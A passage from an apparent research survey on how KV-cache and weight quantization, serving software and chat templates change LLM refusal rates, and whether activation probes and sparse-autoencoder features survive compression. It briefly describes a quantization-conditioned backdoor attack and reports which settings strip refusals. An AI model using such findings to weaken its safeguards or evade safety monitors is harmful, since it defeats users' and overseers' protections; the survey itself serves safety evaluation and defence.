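Xu and colleagues used a more reliable way of scoring refusals and many more models, but they studied rounding rather than eviction. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. AdvBench provided 520 of the prompts, and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, provided 320. Another 450 came from XSTest, including 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. The rest were the 541 IFEval prompts and 63 the researchers wrote themselves. A separate language model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. Its labels matched those of human judges for 94% of a sample of 200 answers.

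Their main measure, which they call ConditionalFlip, is the refusal flip rate, with the 16-bit cache as the reference.

With an 8-bit cache and a separate scale for each token, no model lost more than 3.2% of its AdvBench refusals. At 4 bits, five of the eleven models lost less than 2%: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Yi-1.5-34B and Qwen-2.5-72B. For each model, the table below shows the highest tested precision (8, 4, 3 or 2 bits) at which it lost more than 10% of its AdvBench refusals. The last column gives the model's perplexity at that precision as a multiple of its perplexity with a 16-bit cache.

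| Model | Bits | Refusal flip rate | Perplexity multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | about 6,900 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 1.03 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.6% | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 9.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 20.1% | 1.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 | 98.4% | about 2,700 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | about 330 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2 | 87.2% | about 3,900 |
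| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% | about 250 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 50.0% | 9.9 |

Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail with even less rounding. On the researchers' own prompts, it lost 5 of 18 refusals of direct harmful requests at 6 bits and 15 of 18 at 5 bits. Failures therefore begin anywhere from 6 bits to 2, depending on the model. Size alone doesn't predict where they begin, since Gemma-2-9B withstood more rounding than Mixtral-8x7B, which has five times as many weights.

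Xu and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as silent, meaning that perplexity doesn't reveal it, but their data support this for only a few models. In eight of the eleven rows, perplexity rose about fivefold or more, which any routine check would catch. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity had already risen from 6.52 to 1,803, and its pass rate on IFEval had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. Perplexity can also rise sharply when a model keeps nearly all its refusals. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was nearly five times its normal value, but the model lost only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals.

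That leaves Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-1.5-9B, though Yi's perplexity rose by 26%. The flip rate counts lost refusals but not new ones, which makes a large difference for the first two models. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 50 AdvBench requests it had previously refused and refused 44 it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate hardly changed, from 63.1% to 61.9%. Mixtral-8x7B lost and gained about 40 refusals each, and its overall rate stayed at 72.7%. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a clearer case of weaker safety, because it lost 96 refusals and gained only about six.

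For Mistral-7B, a published overall refusal rate would still be accurate after 4-bit rounding, but a finding about one dangerous request might not be. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B refused fewer AdvBench requests than any of the other models even at 16 bits, so many requests may be near their refusal threshold, where small errors can turn refusals into answers and answers into refusals. A useful control would be to count how many refusals change when the uncompressed model answers the same requests several times at an ordinary sampling temperature.

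The largest flip rate at 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's 90.3%, is hard to interpret. According to the classifier, the model at this precision refused only 10.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests but 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. A model that had only become more compliant would not refuse so many safe prompts. Qwen's perplexity was about 45,000, so it may have been producing broken text that the classifier labelled inconsistently. But human judges told to count garbled answers as refusals found almost the same flip rate, 90.5%, on their sample. Either way, the model is unusable at this precision, and a host would be unlikely to serve it for long.

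### From simulated rounding to a serving engine

In most of these experiments the software rounded each key and value and converted it straight back to 16 bits. This isolates the effect of precision but saves no memory, and a real engine may round differently. Xu and colleagues therefore also served Qwen-2.5-7B with vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, on an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card. They tested two FP8 cache formats on 100 AdvBench requests, 99 of which the model refused with a 16-bit cache.

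Both eight-bit formats use one bit for the sign, but they divide the other seven differently. The e5m2 format uses five bits for the exponent, which sets a number's size range, and two for the mantissa, which sets its position within that range. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. The e4m3 format uses four bits for the exponent and three for the mantissa, so its steps in the same interval are half as large, but it covers a smaller overall range.

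With e5m2, the model answered 30 of the 99 requests it had refused, a flip rate of 30.3% (95% confidence interval 22% to 40%). With e4m3, it answered seven, or 7.1% (3.5% to 14%). These samples are small. In the simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, the same model lost only 0.2% of its refusals. An evaluator therefore needs to know the exact format of an 8-bit cache, because different formats had very different effects on this model.

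A smaller check on AMD hardware supports the same conclusion. Of 19 refusals, Qwen-2.5-7B lost one with cache entries stored as 8-bit integers, three with an FP8 format and all 19 with 4-bit integers. These tests confirm that the simulation captures a real effect, but they all use the most fragile model in the study.

### Diagnosing the damage and repairing it

A small change to the storage scheme can often make rounding safer, but the right change differs between models. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the flip rate to 1.9%, while giving each group of 64 channels its own scale left it at 88.2%. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, group scales reduced the flip rate to 2.7%, while keeping the first two layers at 16 bits left it at 79.2%.

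To choose between such repairs, Xu and colleagues turn their comparison of shared and separate scales into a diagnostic called per-channel reduction:

$$\text{per-channel reduction}=1-\frac{\text{flip rate with separate scales}}{\text{flip rate with one shared scale}}$$

In Mistral-7B, rounding only the most sensitive layer to 3 bits with one scale shared across channels flipped 34.2% of refusals. Giving each channel its own scale cut this to about 7.9%, a per-channel reduction of 76.9%. A large reduction suggests that outlier channels caused the damage and that finer scales will help, while a small one suggests that finer scales won't help much.

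The full protocol has four steps:

1. The host rounds one layer at a time to the planned precision, keeps the others at 16 bits, and counts the lost refusals on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the most losses is the critical layer.
2. It counts how many layers lose more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals when rounded alone. If damage is spread over many layers, repairing one of them may achieve little.
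3. It measures the per-channel reduction at the critical layer, normally on 20 prompts.
4. It chooses a repair. Below 30%, it keeps the critical layers at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, it keeps the most critical layer at 16 bits and uses groups of 64 channels elsewhere. Above 70%, it uses the groups alone, or adds 16-bit layers if many layers are sensitive.

The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes per model on one GPU. Generating the 16-bit baseline answers took about 1.5 hours, and a full set of tests at every precision took up to ten hours. The repairs slowed serving by less than 1%.

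The chosen repair lowered the flip rate in all nine of the study's main models. Llama-3.1-8B had lost only four refusals at 4 bits, so there was little to recover. In the other eight, the share of flips removed ranged from 52.0% in Mistral-7B, where the flip rate fell from 15.2% to 7.3%, to 97.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most repairs enlarged the cache by 3% to 7%, but Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits and 47% more cache memory. The method also chose a successful repair for OLMo-2-7B, which comes from a model family the researchers hadn't used to develop the method.

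These recovery rates are better established than the diagnostic itself. Gemma-2-9B's per-channel reduction of 100% is based on three lost refusals, and Mistral-Small-24B's 75% on four. A single different answer could move a model like Mistral-Small-24B into another category. The researchers recommend adding prompts when the uncertainty range crosses a boundary. Some of the reported repairs also don't follow the rule in step 4. For example, Yi-1.5-9B, with a per-channel reduction of 50% and 33 sensitive layers out of 48, received only the group scales.

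Keeping the first four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two, so more protection was not always better. This result and the penalty that backfired in *AnchorKV* are reasons to run the refusal test after a repair as well as before it.

### Which tested settings users are likely to meet

Some evidence suggests that compression leaves safety unchanged. *AnchorKV* cites the RobustKV study (Jiang et al., 2024) as finding that SnapKV at typical compression rates barely changes how often jailbreak attacks succeed. The five models that lost almost no refusals at 4 bits are further evidence. These results are compatible with the findings that compression harms safety, because the studies differ in model, compressor and amount of compression. For example, SnapKV and FastKV both rank tokens by attention, but FastKV also withholds most tokens from the later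 layers.

How much the harmful results matter to users depends on what hosts run, and none of the three studies surveyed that. The vLLM test comes closest to a real service because it used a standard option of a standard engine, but it is also one of the smallest experiments, with one unusually fragile model and 100 requests.

The simulated 4-bit results are less certain to apply in practice. Xu and colleagues consider one scale per token representative of production engines, but a host compressing to 4 bits can choose a more careful scheme. With KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale, Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at 4 bits fell from 90.3% to 13.8%, and Mistral-7B's from 15.2% to 9.5%. Most of the 2-bit results matter little in practice, because the models can barely predict ordinary text at that precision.

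Eviction is harder to judge. All the eviction experiments used research implementations, and *SAW-INT4* found that many published compression methods fit poorly into real serving systems. A host might plausibly trim a shared system prompt, because every request has to read it. But this may save little memory, since the host can store one copy of that prompt's cache for all users. Hosts have much more reason to evict in long conversations, but the confidentiality experiment has no direct counterpart in that setting.

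Prompt length seems to matter less when the cache is rounded. Xu and colleagues placed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before harmful requests and rounded the cache to 4 bits. Mistral-7B's flip rate varied between 1.5% and 13.8% with no upward trend, and Qwen-2.5-7B's stayed above 90%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changed the average flip rates of four models by less than five percentage points. Short tests with deterministic output may therefore be adequate for a rounded cache, even though hosts mostly round the cache to handle long texts.

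All the models in these experiments have open weights. The largest has 72 billion parameters, and the newest dates from early 2025. Their onsets differ too much to infer the onset of a newer or larger model. The most informative next experiment would be modest. It would run the full set of AdvBench requests on several current models, served by a real engine with each of its FP8 cache formats, and count new refusals as well as lost ones.

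## Experiments on refusals with quantized weights and different serving software

Rounding the weights permanently changes a model, so it affects every request, short or long. The developer is often not involved. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often use a single command to make the 4-bit copies that run on phones and laptops. The command's rounding method determines which weights change and in which direction.

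### Three ways to round the weights

Round-to-nearest is the grid rounding described earlier, applied to small groups of weights, often 64 at a time. It needs no sample text and doesn't account for how much each rounding error affects the model's output.

GPTQ is designed to keep each layer's output close to the original. It first runs calibration data, a small set of sample texts, through the model to record the layer's inputs. It then rounds the weights one at a time, adjusting those not yet rounded to make up for each error. Suppose two weights, 0.26 and 0.36, always multiply equal inputs and must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. Round-to-nearest gives 0.3 and 0.4, whose sum is 0.08 too high. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, lowers the second by 0.04 to 0.32, and then rounds that to 0.3, so the sum is 0.02 too low.

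AWQ uses calibration data to find the input channels with the largest activations, because errors in the weights that multiply them affect the output most. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the matching inputs down, so a rounding error of the same size has less effect. This may make other weights somewhat less accurate.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a self-published report from a research project on consumer hardware, points out that neither GPTQ nor AWQ distinguishes the weights that matter for refusals from the rest.

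### Fewer refusals, same text quality

The most alarming results on these two methods come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026). The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format. Forty use GGUF, the file format of the open-source engine llama.cpp, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 2.5, and the other eleven are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ models. Kadadekar measured text quality on ordinary tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, mainly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

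In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ cases, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, and the quality score rose by more than eight points. In the other four cases, all Qwen2.5 models, the refusal rate fell by 14 to 48 points, but quality also fell by more than two points.

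The models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights, and refusal rates fell by more than 50 points only in models with fewer than three billion. Mistral-7B's rate fell by only 12 to 16 points, but by the same scoring it refused just 24% of the requests before quantization with AWQ or GPTQ. A fall of 16 points therefore removed two thirds of its refusals, about the same proportion as in Llama 3.2 1B, so the smaller fall doesn't show that larger models are safer.

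That 24% is itself doubtful. The headline figures match those of a program that searches each answer for about 15 stock refusal phrases and misses contractions such as "I can't". When a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the same Mistral answers, it counted 91% as refusals. Banterhearts, which published a longer account of the same data, gives the judge's refusal rates for the four smaller models:

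| Model | 16-bit, in Ollama | 4-bit GGUF, in Ollama | 4-bit AWQ, in Transformers | 4-bit GPTQ, in Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 | 70.0% | 72.7% | not tested | 41.9% |

By the judge's scoring, refusals fall by 16 to 44 points under AWQ and GPTQ. These falls are large, though most are smaller than the phrase matcher found. The fall may be larger for one of the two 7-billion-parameter models, because Kadadekar lists a judged change of 57 points for AWQ that none of the models in the table can account for. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. So the choice of scorer explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

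The software is a more serious problem. All the large falls in the table are in the last two columns, where the models differ from the baseline in both quantization method and software. Kadadekar ran the 16-bit and GGUF models in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ models in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The paper doesn't mention chat templates. Banterhearts states that the prompts were identical, but Ollama wraps each prompt in a template stored with the model, while Transformers adds one only if the researcher's code calls for it, so identical prompts can reach the model as different tokens.

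The rise in Llama 3.2 1B's quality score is another reason for suspicion. Banterhearts suggests the model scored higher because it wrote fluent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, but the quality tests consisted of ordinary tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse. A different prompt format could raise a model's score by eight points, which rounding to 4 bits rarely does.

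### Sixteen bits can look less safe than four

An earlier experiment by the same project suggests how large the effect of serving software could be. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit models in Ollama with 16-bit versions in vLLM and in TGI, Hugging Face's serving engine. All four setups ran the same 868 prompts at temperature zero.

Llama 3.2 1B had an overall safety score of 0.86 at 4 bits and 0.88 at 8 bits in Ollama, but 0.63 at 16 bits in either of the other engines. Its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts, which add wording to a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, was at least 92.5% in Ollama and 50% in the others. The gap in overall safety between Ollama and the other engines was about six points for Llama 3.2 3B and between three and seven for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Lost precision can't explain the lower scores, since the 16-bit model, which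 had the most precise weights, refused least.

Banterhearts suggests that the chat template may explain the difference between engines. The GGUF files used by Ollama contain their own template, while vLLM and TGI read theirs from a separate configuration file. The answers fit this explanation. vLLM and TGI gave answers with heavily overlapping wording, and so did the two Ollama versions, but Ollama answers shared only 20–28% of their tokens with the 16-bit answers from vLLM and TGI. Small rounding differences between engines would be unlikely to produce such a clear split. However, the experiment never changed the template alone, so the cause is unproven.

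The scores also come from the phrase matcher, which agreed with a language-model judge only slightly more often than chance. If one template leads a model to write "I cannot" and the other "I can't", the matcher will count fewer refusals even though the model refused just as often.

Both studies used the same kinds of harmful prompts and the same matcher, so their results can be combined for a rough estimate. Across the 100 direct requests and 120 jailbreaks, 16-bit Llama 3.2 1B refused 94% in Ollama but about 52% in vLLM. In Transformers, the AWQ version refused 32% and the GPTQ version 25%. If Transformers presented the prompts as vLLM did, about 42 of the 62 to 68 points that the June study attributes to quantization came from the change in software, and the remaining 20 to 26 came from rounding the weights.

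A dangerous answer is just as bad for the user whether quantization or the chat template caused it, but the two causes need different fixes. Correcting a template takes a host almost no effort, while storing more bits per weight takes more memory. A host that wrongly blames quantization may go back to 16-bit weights and still have the faulty template.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the causes, an evaluator can start from the evaluated configuration and move to the served one in steps, with the same requests and the same scorer throughout:

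| Run | Weights | Software | Chat template | Change from the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Evaluator's | Evaluator's | None: this is the reference |
| B | Original | Host's | Evaluator's | Software |
| C | Quantized | Host's | Evaluator's | Quantization |
| D | Quantized | Host's | Host's | Template |

In runs A to C, the evaluator should convert each prompt to tokens once and send those tokens to both engines, because sending text lets each engine add its own markers. The evaluator must also fix the whole template, including any system prompt or date it inserts. Run D matches what users get, so the difference between runs A and D measures the total change in safety. Comparing each run with the next shows where the change comes from.

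The measured effect of each step may depend on the order of the steps. If rounding the weights reduces refusals only when the template is poor, the whole loss would appear in the table as an effect of the template. Running the original weights with the host's template would show whether this had happened.

It also helps to test a change that should have no effect. Kaya ran the same 16-bit model twice and got identical text, then switched to 8-bit weights, which hardly affected how well the model predicted text. The overall rate of harmful answers stayed about the same in all three models tested, but the label changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. A refusal flip rate of a few per cent can therefore occur without a general loss of safety, as in the cache results for Mistral-7B. Evaluators should report the net change in the refusal rate alongside the flip rate.

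Kaya also carried out the step from A to B. With a fixed date in Llama's template and the same tokens sent to both engines, two 16-bit models gave harmful answers at similar rates in llama.cpp and in MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. The rates differed between engines by 2.5 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Only one of the two models, Llama 3.2 3B, was also in the Banterhearts comparison, and Kaya did not test vLLM or TGI. Still, one would expect this result if most of the gap that Banterhearts found came from the input.

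### Rounding with the input held fixed

After controlling for the software and template, Kaya found that 4-bit rounding could increase or decrease refusals. The study ran two tests on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the forced-start test, the researcher supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free-start test, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated its own opening.

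After round-to-nearest quantization to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of forced starts, up from 18.0%. Kaya also labeled answers without knowing which model had written them, and found a rise of 19 points, with a wide 95% interval of 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B changed in the other test, where it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. This wasn't a clear gain in safety, because the model also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

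To test whether any errors as large as the real rounding errors would have the same effect, Kaya built models with artificial errors of that size, either by shuffling the real ones or by drawing random numbers. On average, these models behaved almost like the originals. Reversing the sign of every real error shifted the results in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was significant by itself. Adding only half of the real error to Llama-3.2-3B made it 5.8 points less compliant, and the change in its text predictions was probably too small for a perplexity check to detect.

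The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, and different methods produce different patterns at the same number of bits. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations by 4.8 points but had no clear effect on Llama-3.2-3B. GPTQ made Llama-3.2-3B 5.2 points less compliant. The common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model significantly. An evaluator who has tested one 4-bit version of a model can't assume that another behaves the same.

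In the June comparison, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points with GPTQ and AWQ. In Kaya's single-engine comparison, the same model complied no more often with GPTQ than without quantization, and about as often with AWQ. Kaya used different prompts and different implementations of the two methods, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other. But a software or template fault would produce a difference in this direction.

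### Temperature and precision together

Most of these tests used deterministic output, whereas hosts often sample. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three precisions (16 bits, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 answers. Six language models judged the answers.

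Changing precision alone had little effect on most models. With 4-bit weights, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature often changed the average attack success only modestly, but it made individual decisions much less stable. In vulnerable models, the researchers' measure of this instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1. Even a low average can mean a large practical risk, because if a model answers a dangerous request 5% of the time, a user who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18–28% of the prompts, the model refused under some combinations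 and complied under others, with the same weights.

Prasad and Pal describe the combined effect of quantization and a higher temperature as mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If 4-bit weights alone raised attack success by five points and a higher temperature alone by three, that sum would be eight. The paper's index of damage beyond the sum ran from −0.195 to +0.045. Because the two settings did not systematically worsen each other's effects, an evaluator can run fewer tests by studying precision and temperature separately and then checking a few combinations. However, every 8-bit model used GPTQ and every 4-bit model used AWQ, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of bits from that of the rounding method.

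Whether temperature raises the average risk depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that a higher temperature made plain harmful prompts succeed more often, but generally made harmful prompts with random changes to their characters succeed less often.

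### Eight bits, GGUF and larger models

The evidence that quantization is harmless is strongest at 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit models differed significantly from its 16-bit original after correction for the number of tests. In Kadadekar's study, the judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points in the four 8-bit models with a 16-bit baseline. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* reports that models stayed safe even with both weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, while 4-bit weights tended to reduce safety, by 10.5% in Llama 3. The three groups agree despite using different prompts and software, so large losses at 8 bits are unlikely for ordinary models of this size, although most samples are too small to exclude a change of a few points.

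Some 4-bit formats do nearly as well. The 4-bit GGUF and 16-bit columns in the table of judged refusals come from the same software, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the June study. No model in it lost more than 1.3 points. The largest change in either direction was 2.7 points across all six models, including the two with about seven billion weights. For those two, the baseline was itself an 8-bit model. Problems were more common at 3 bits and below.

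Older studies also found that quantization can make models either safer or less safe. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one study found that moderate quantization may improve resistance to jailbreaks, and another found that it helped against attacks prepared on a different model but made direct attacks more successful. *Silent Alarm* cites work in which 4-bit models were sometimes more trustworthy than those with coarser rounding. Testing only one kind of attack could therefore be misleading about the harm or the benefit of quantization.

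There is less evidence on larger models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* cites a 2025 finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods than small ones. This is consistent with the accuracy results for Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion weights, and with the 72-billion-weight model that kept nearly all its refusals with a 4-bit cache. However, neither of those experiments measured refusals with rounded weights. Running A to C on a model with 70 billion or more weights, at 8 bits and with two different 4-bit methods, would be more informative than another test on small models.

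None of the models in these results were designed to fail. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* reports that someone can build a model to look safe at full precision and misbehave once quantized. Average results from ordinary models therefore offer no protection against a hostile supplier.

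## Experiments on probes and learned features in quantized models

A quantized model may refuse as often as the original and still have different activations, which would affect any interpretability tool fitted to the original. Two studies by Duan seem to conflict on how serious this is. In the one on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), nearly half of the active features in Gemma-2-2B did not survive 6-bit rounding. In the other, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), probes trained on the original models almost always kept working after quantization, even at 4 bits.

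### Features in a rounded model

The feature study used two models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Duan ran the original and rounded versions on the same encyclopedia text and passed activations from one layer through the same frozen autoencoder. The rounding was round-to-nearest, with one scale for each output channel of a weight matrix. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two versions:

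$$\text{correlation}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

Here x and y are the feature's activations in the original and rounded models. Their covariance, cov(x, y), is large when they rise and fall together from token to token, and each σ is a standard deviation. A feature counts as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. The analysis includes only features active on more than one token in a thousand, which leaves 7,144 in Gemma and 5,688 in Pythia.

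| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

The survival rates depend heavily on the cutoff. At 6 bits, the median correlation in Gemma was 0.903, just above the cutoff, so about half the features survived. None fell below 0.5. For Pythia at 6 bits, a cutoff of 0.80 would raise the survival rate from 62.4% to 80.1%, and a cutoff of 0.95 would lower it to 44.4%. Most of the features that fail at 6 bits are therefore only partly degraded.

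The choice of layer mattered even more. At layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 62.4% at layer 4, so a survival rate from one layer is a poor guide to the rest of the model. The difference may be due to rounding errors from more layers having accumulated by layer 4, but it could also be due to each layer having its own autoencoder.

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while 18.7% of Gemma's features degraded, which is Duan's main evidence that perplexity can fail to reflect internal changes. Perplexity improved by 6.3% to 6.7% on five random samples of text, so the improvement wasn't due to the choice of sample. The errors in the weights at 7 bits were between those at 8 and 6, so the rounding wasn't faulty either.

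However, Gemma predicted text very badly even before rounding. Its perplexity was 458.5, compared with 67.8 for Pythia, which has about a thirtieth as many weights. Duan gave Gemma shorter blocks of text, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. With overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, Gemma's perplexity was 46.4, still high for a model of its size. One possible cause is a missing start-of-text marker. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* places this marker at the start of every window when scoring the same model.

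A small improvement in a model that predicts this poorly is weak evidence about perplexity checks in ordinary use. The feature measurements came from the same setup as the 458.5 figure, so they may also differ in a model running normally.

A milder claim, that perplexity underestimates damage, has better support. Sathyanarayanan and Xu, in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers*, rounded activations to 4 bits. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings compared within the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. An engineer could therefore use perplexity to choose between these settings, but not to conclude that the chosen one does little harm.

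### Predicting which features survive

Duan accurately predicted which features would survive at 6 bits using only statistics from the original model: how rarely a feature is active, its average and peak activation, and how far the peak exceeds the average. The AUC was 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen surviving feature scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

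Peak activation was the best single predictor of whether a feature survived quantization. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This would be expected if rounding adds errors of similar size to all features, because an error of 1 is small for a feature that peaks at 50 but large for one that peaks at 2. Rare features were no less likely to survive than common ones after accounting for the other statistics.

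The same features also tended to fail when Duan set the smallest weights (about 16–18% of the total) to zero instead of rounding them, matching the 6-bit perplexity as closely as possible. Of the features that failed under either method, 79% in Gemma and 86% in Pythia failed under both. Weak features thus seem vulnerable to compression in general. A researcher who has published a finding about a particular feature can use its peak activation as a quick first indication of whether to recheck it.

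An autoencoder can still describe a compressed model well overall when many of its features have changed. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used an activation-aware method to remove half the weights from the main matrices of Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the original autoencoder with one trained on the pruned model. In one test, they replaced the model's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and scored how well this preserved the model's predictions. The original autoencoder scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. Strong features probably contribute most to a reconstruction, and those are the features that survived in Duan's experiments.

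Describing a compressed model may not require a new autoencoder, and training one might not recover a particular finding anyway. Duan cites earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, so a feature labelled "requests about weapons" might have no exact counterpart in the new autoencoder. A more direct test would be to run labelled requests through the quantized model and check whether the old feature still responds to them.

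Correlation also doesn't show whether a feature affects the model's answers. Duan cites a pruning study in which a feature's survival did not necessarily predict its causal importance, and names causal tests as the next step. For example, if switching off a feature in the original model suppresses a refusal, a researcher can test whether switching off the same feature in the quantized model does too.

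### Probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to modified versions of the same models. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, detecting high-stakes situations, and distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe, a task Duan calls refusal-compliance. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

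Some modifications involved only quantization, while others involved fine-tuning, or further training. Duan used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A host can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains the same kind of matrices on top of a 4-bit model.

A test cell is one combination of model, task, modification, layer and training sample. The probe worked acceptably on the original model in all 2,520 cells. A large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the modification.

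| Modification | Test cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

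Quantization alone caused large drops in 16 of 840 cells, or 1.9%. The cells come from 28 combinations of model, task and quantization method, each repeated at six layers with five training samples. Duan gives a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, but this treats the repeats as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference from fine-tuning is still far too large to be due to sampling error.

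Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the LoRA matrices were merged, so this serving choice seems not to require a new probe test. QLoRA looks worse than LoRA in the table, but the two aren't directly comparable because the LoRA rows average over training for general instructions, safety and privacy, while QLoRA was used only for safety training.

Probes were also more fragile on some tasks than on others. Across all modifications, 57.1% of cells for the personal-information probe had large drops, compared with 7.9% for the refusal-compliance probe. One reason may be that some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information.

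Duan also tried to predict which probes would degrade before testing them on the modified model. The predictions used the task, the type of modification and properties of the original probe and its activations. To test the predictions on new kinds of modification, Duan held out one family of modifications at a time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. When Duan instead held out one of the two models, the correlation improved only from 0.64 to 0.67, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a new model. The predictions can help decide which probes to test first, but Duan warns against using them in place of a test.

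### Repairing a probe without labels

In 42 cells, training a new probe on the modified model restored a median of 98.1% of the lost accuracy. The information was therefore still in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used.

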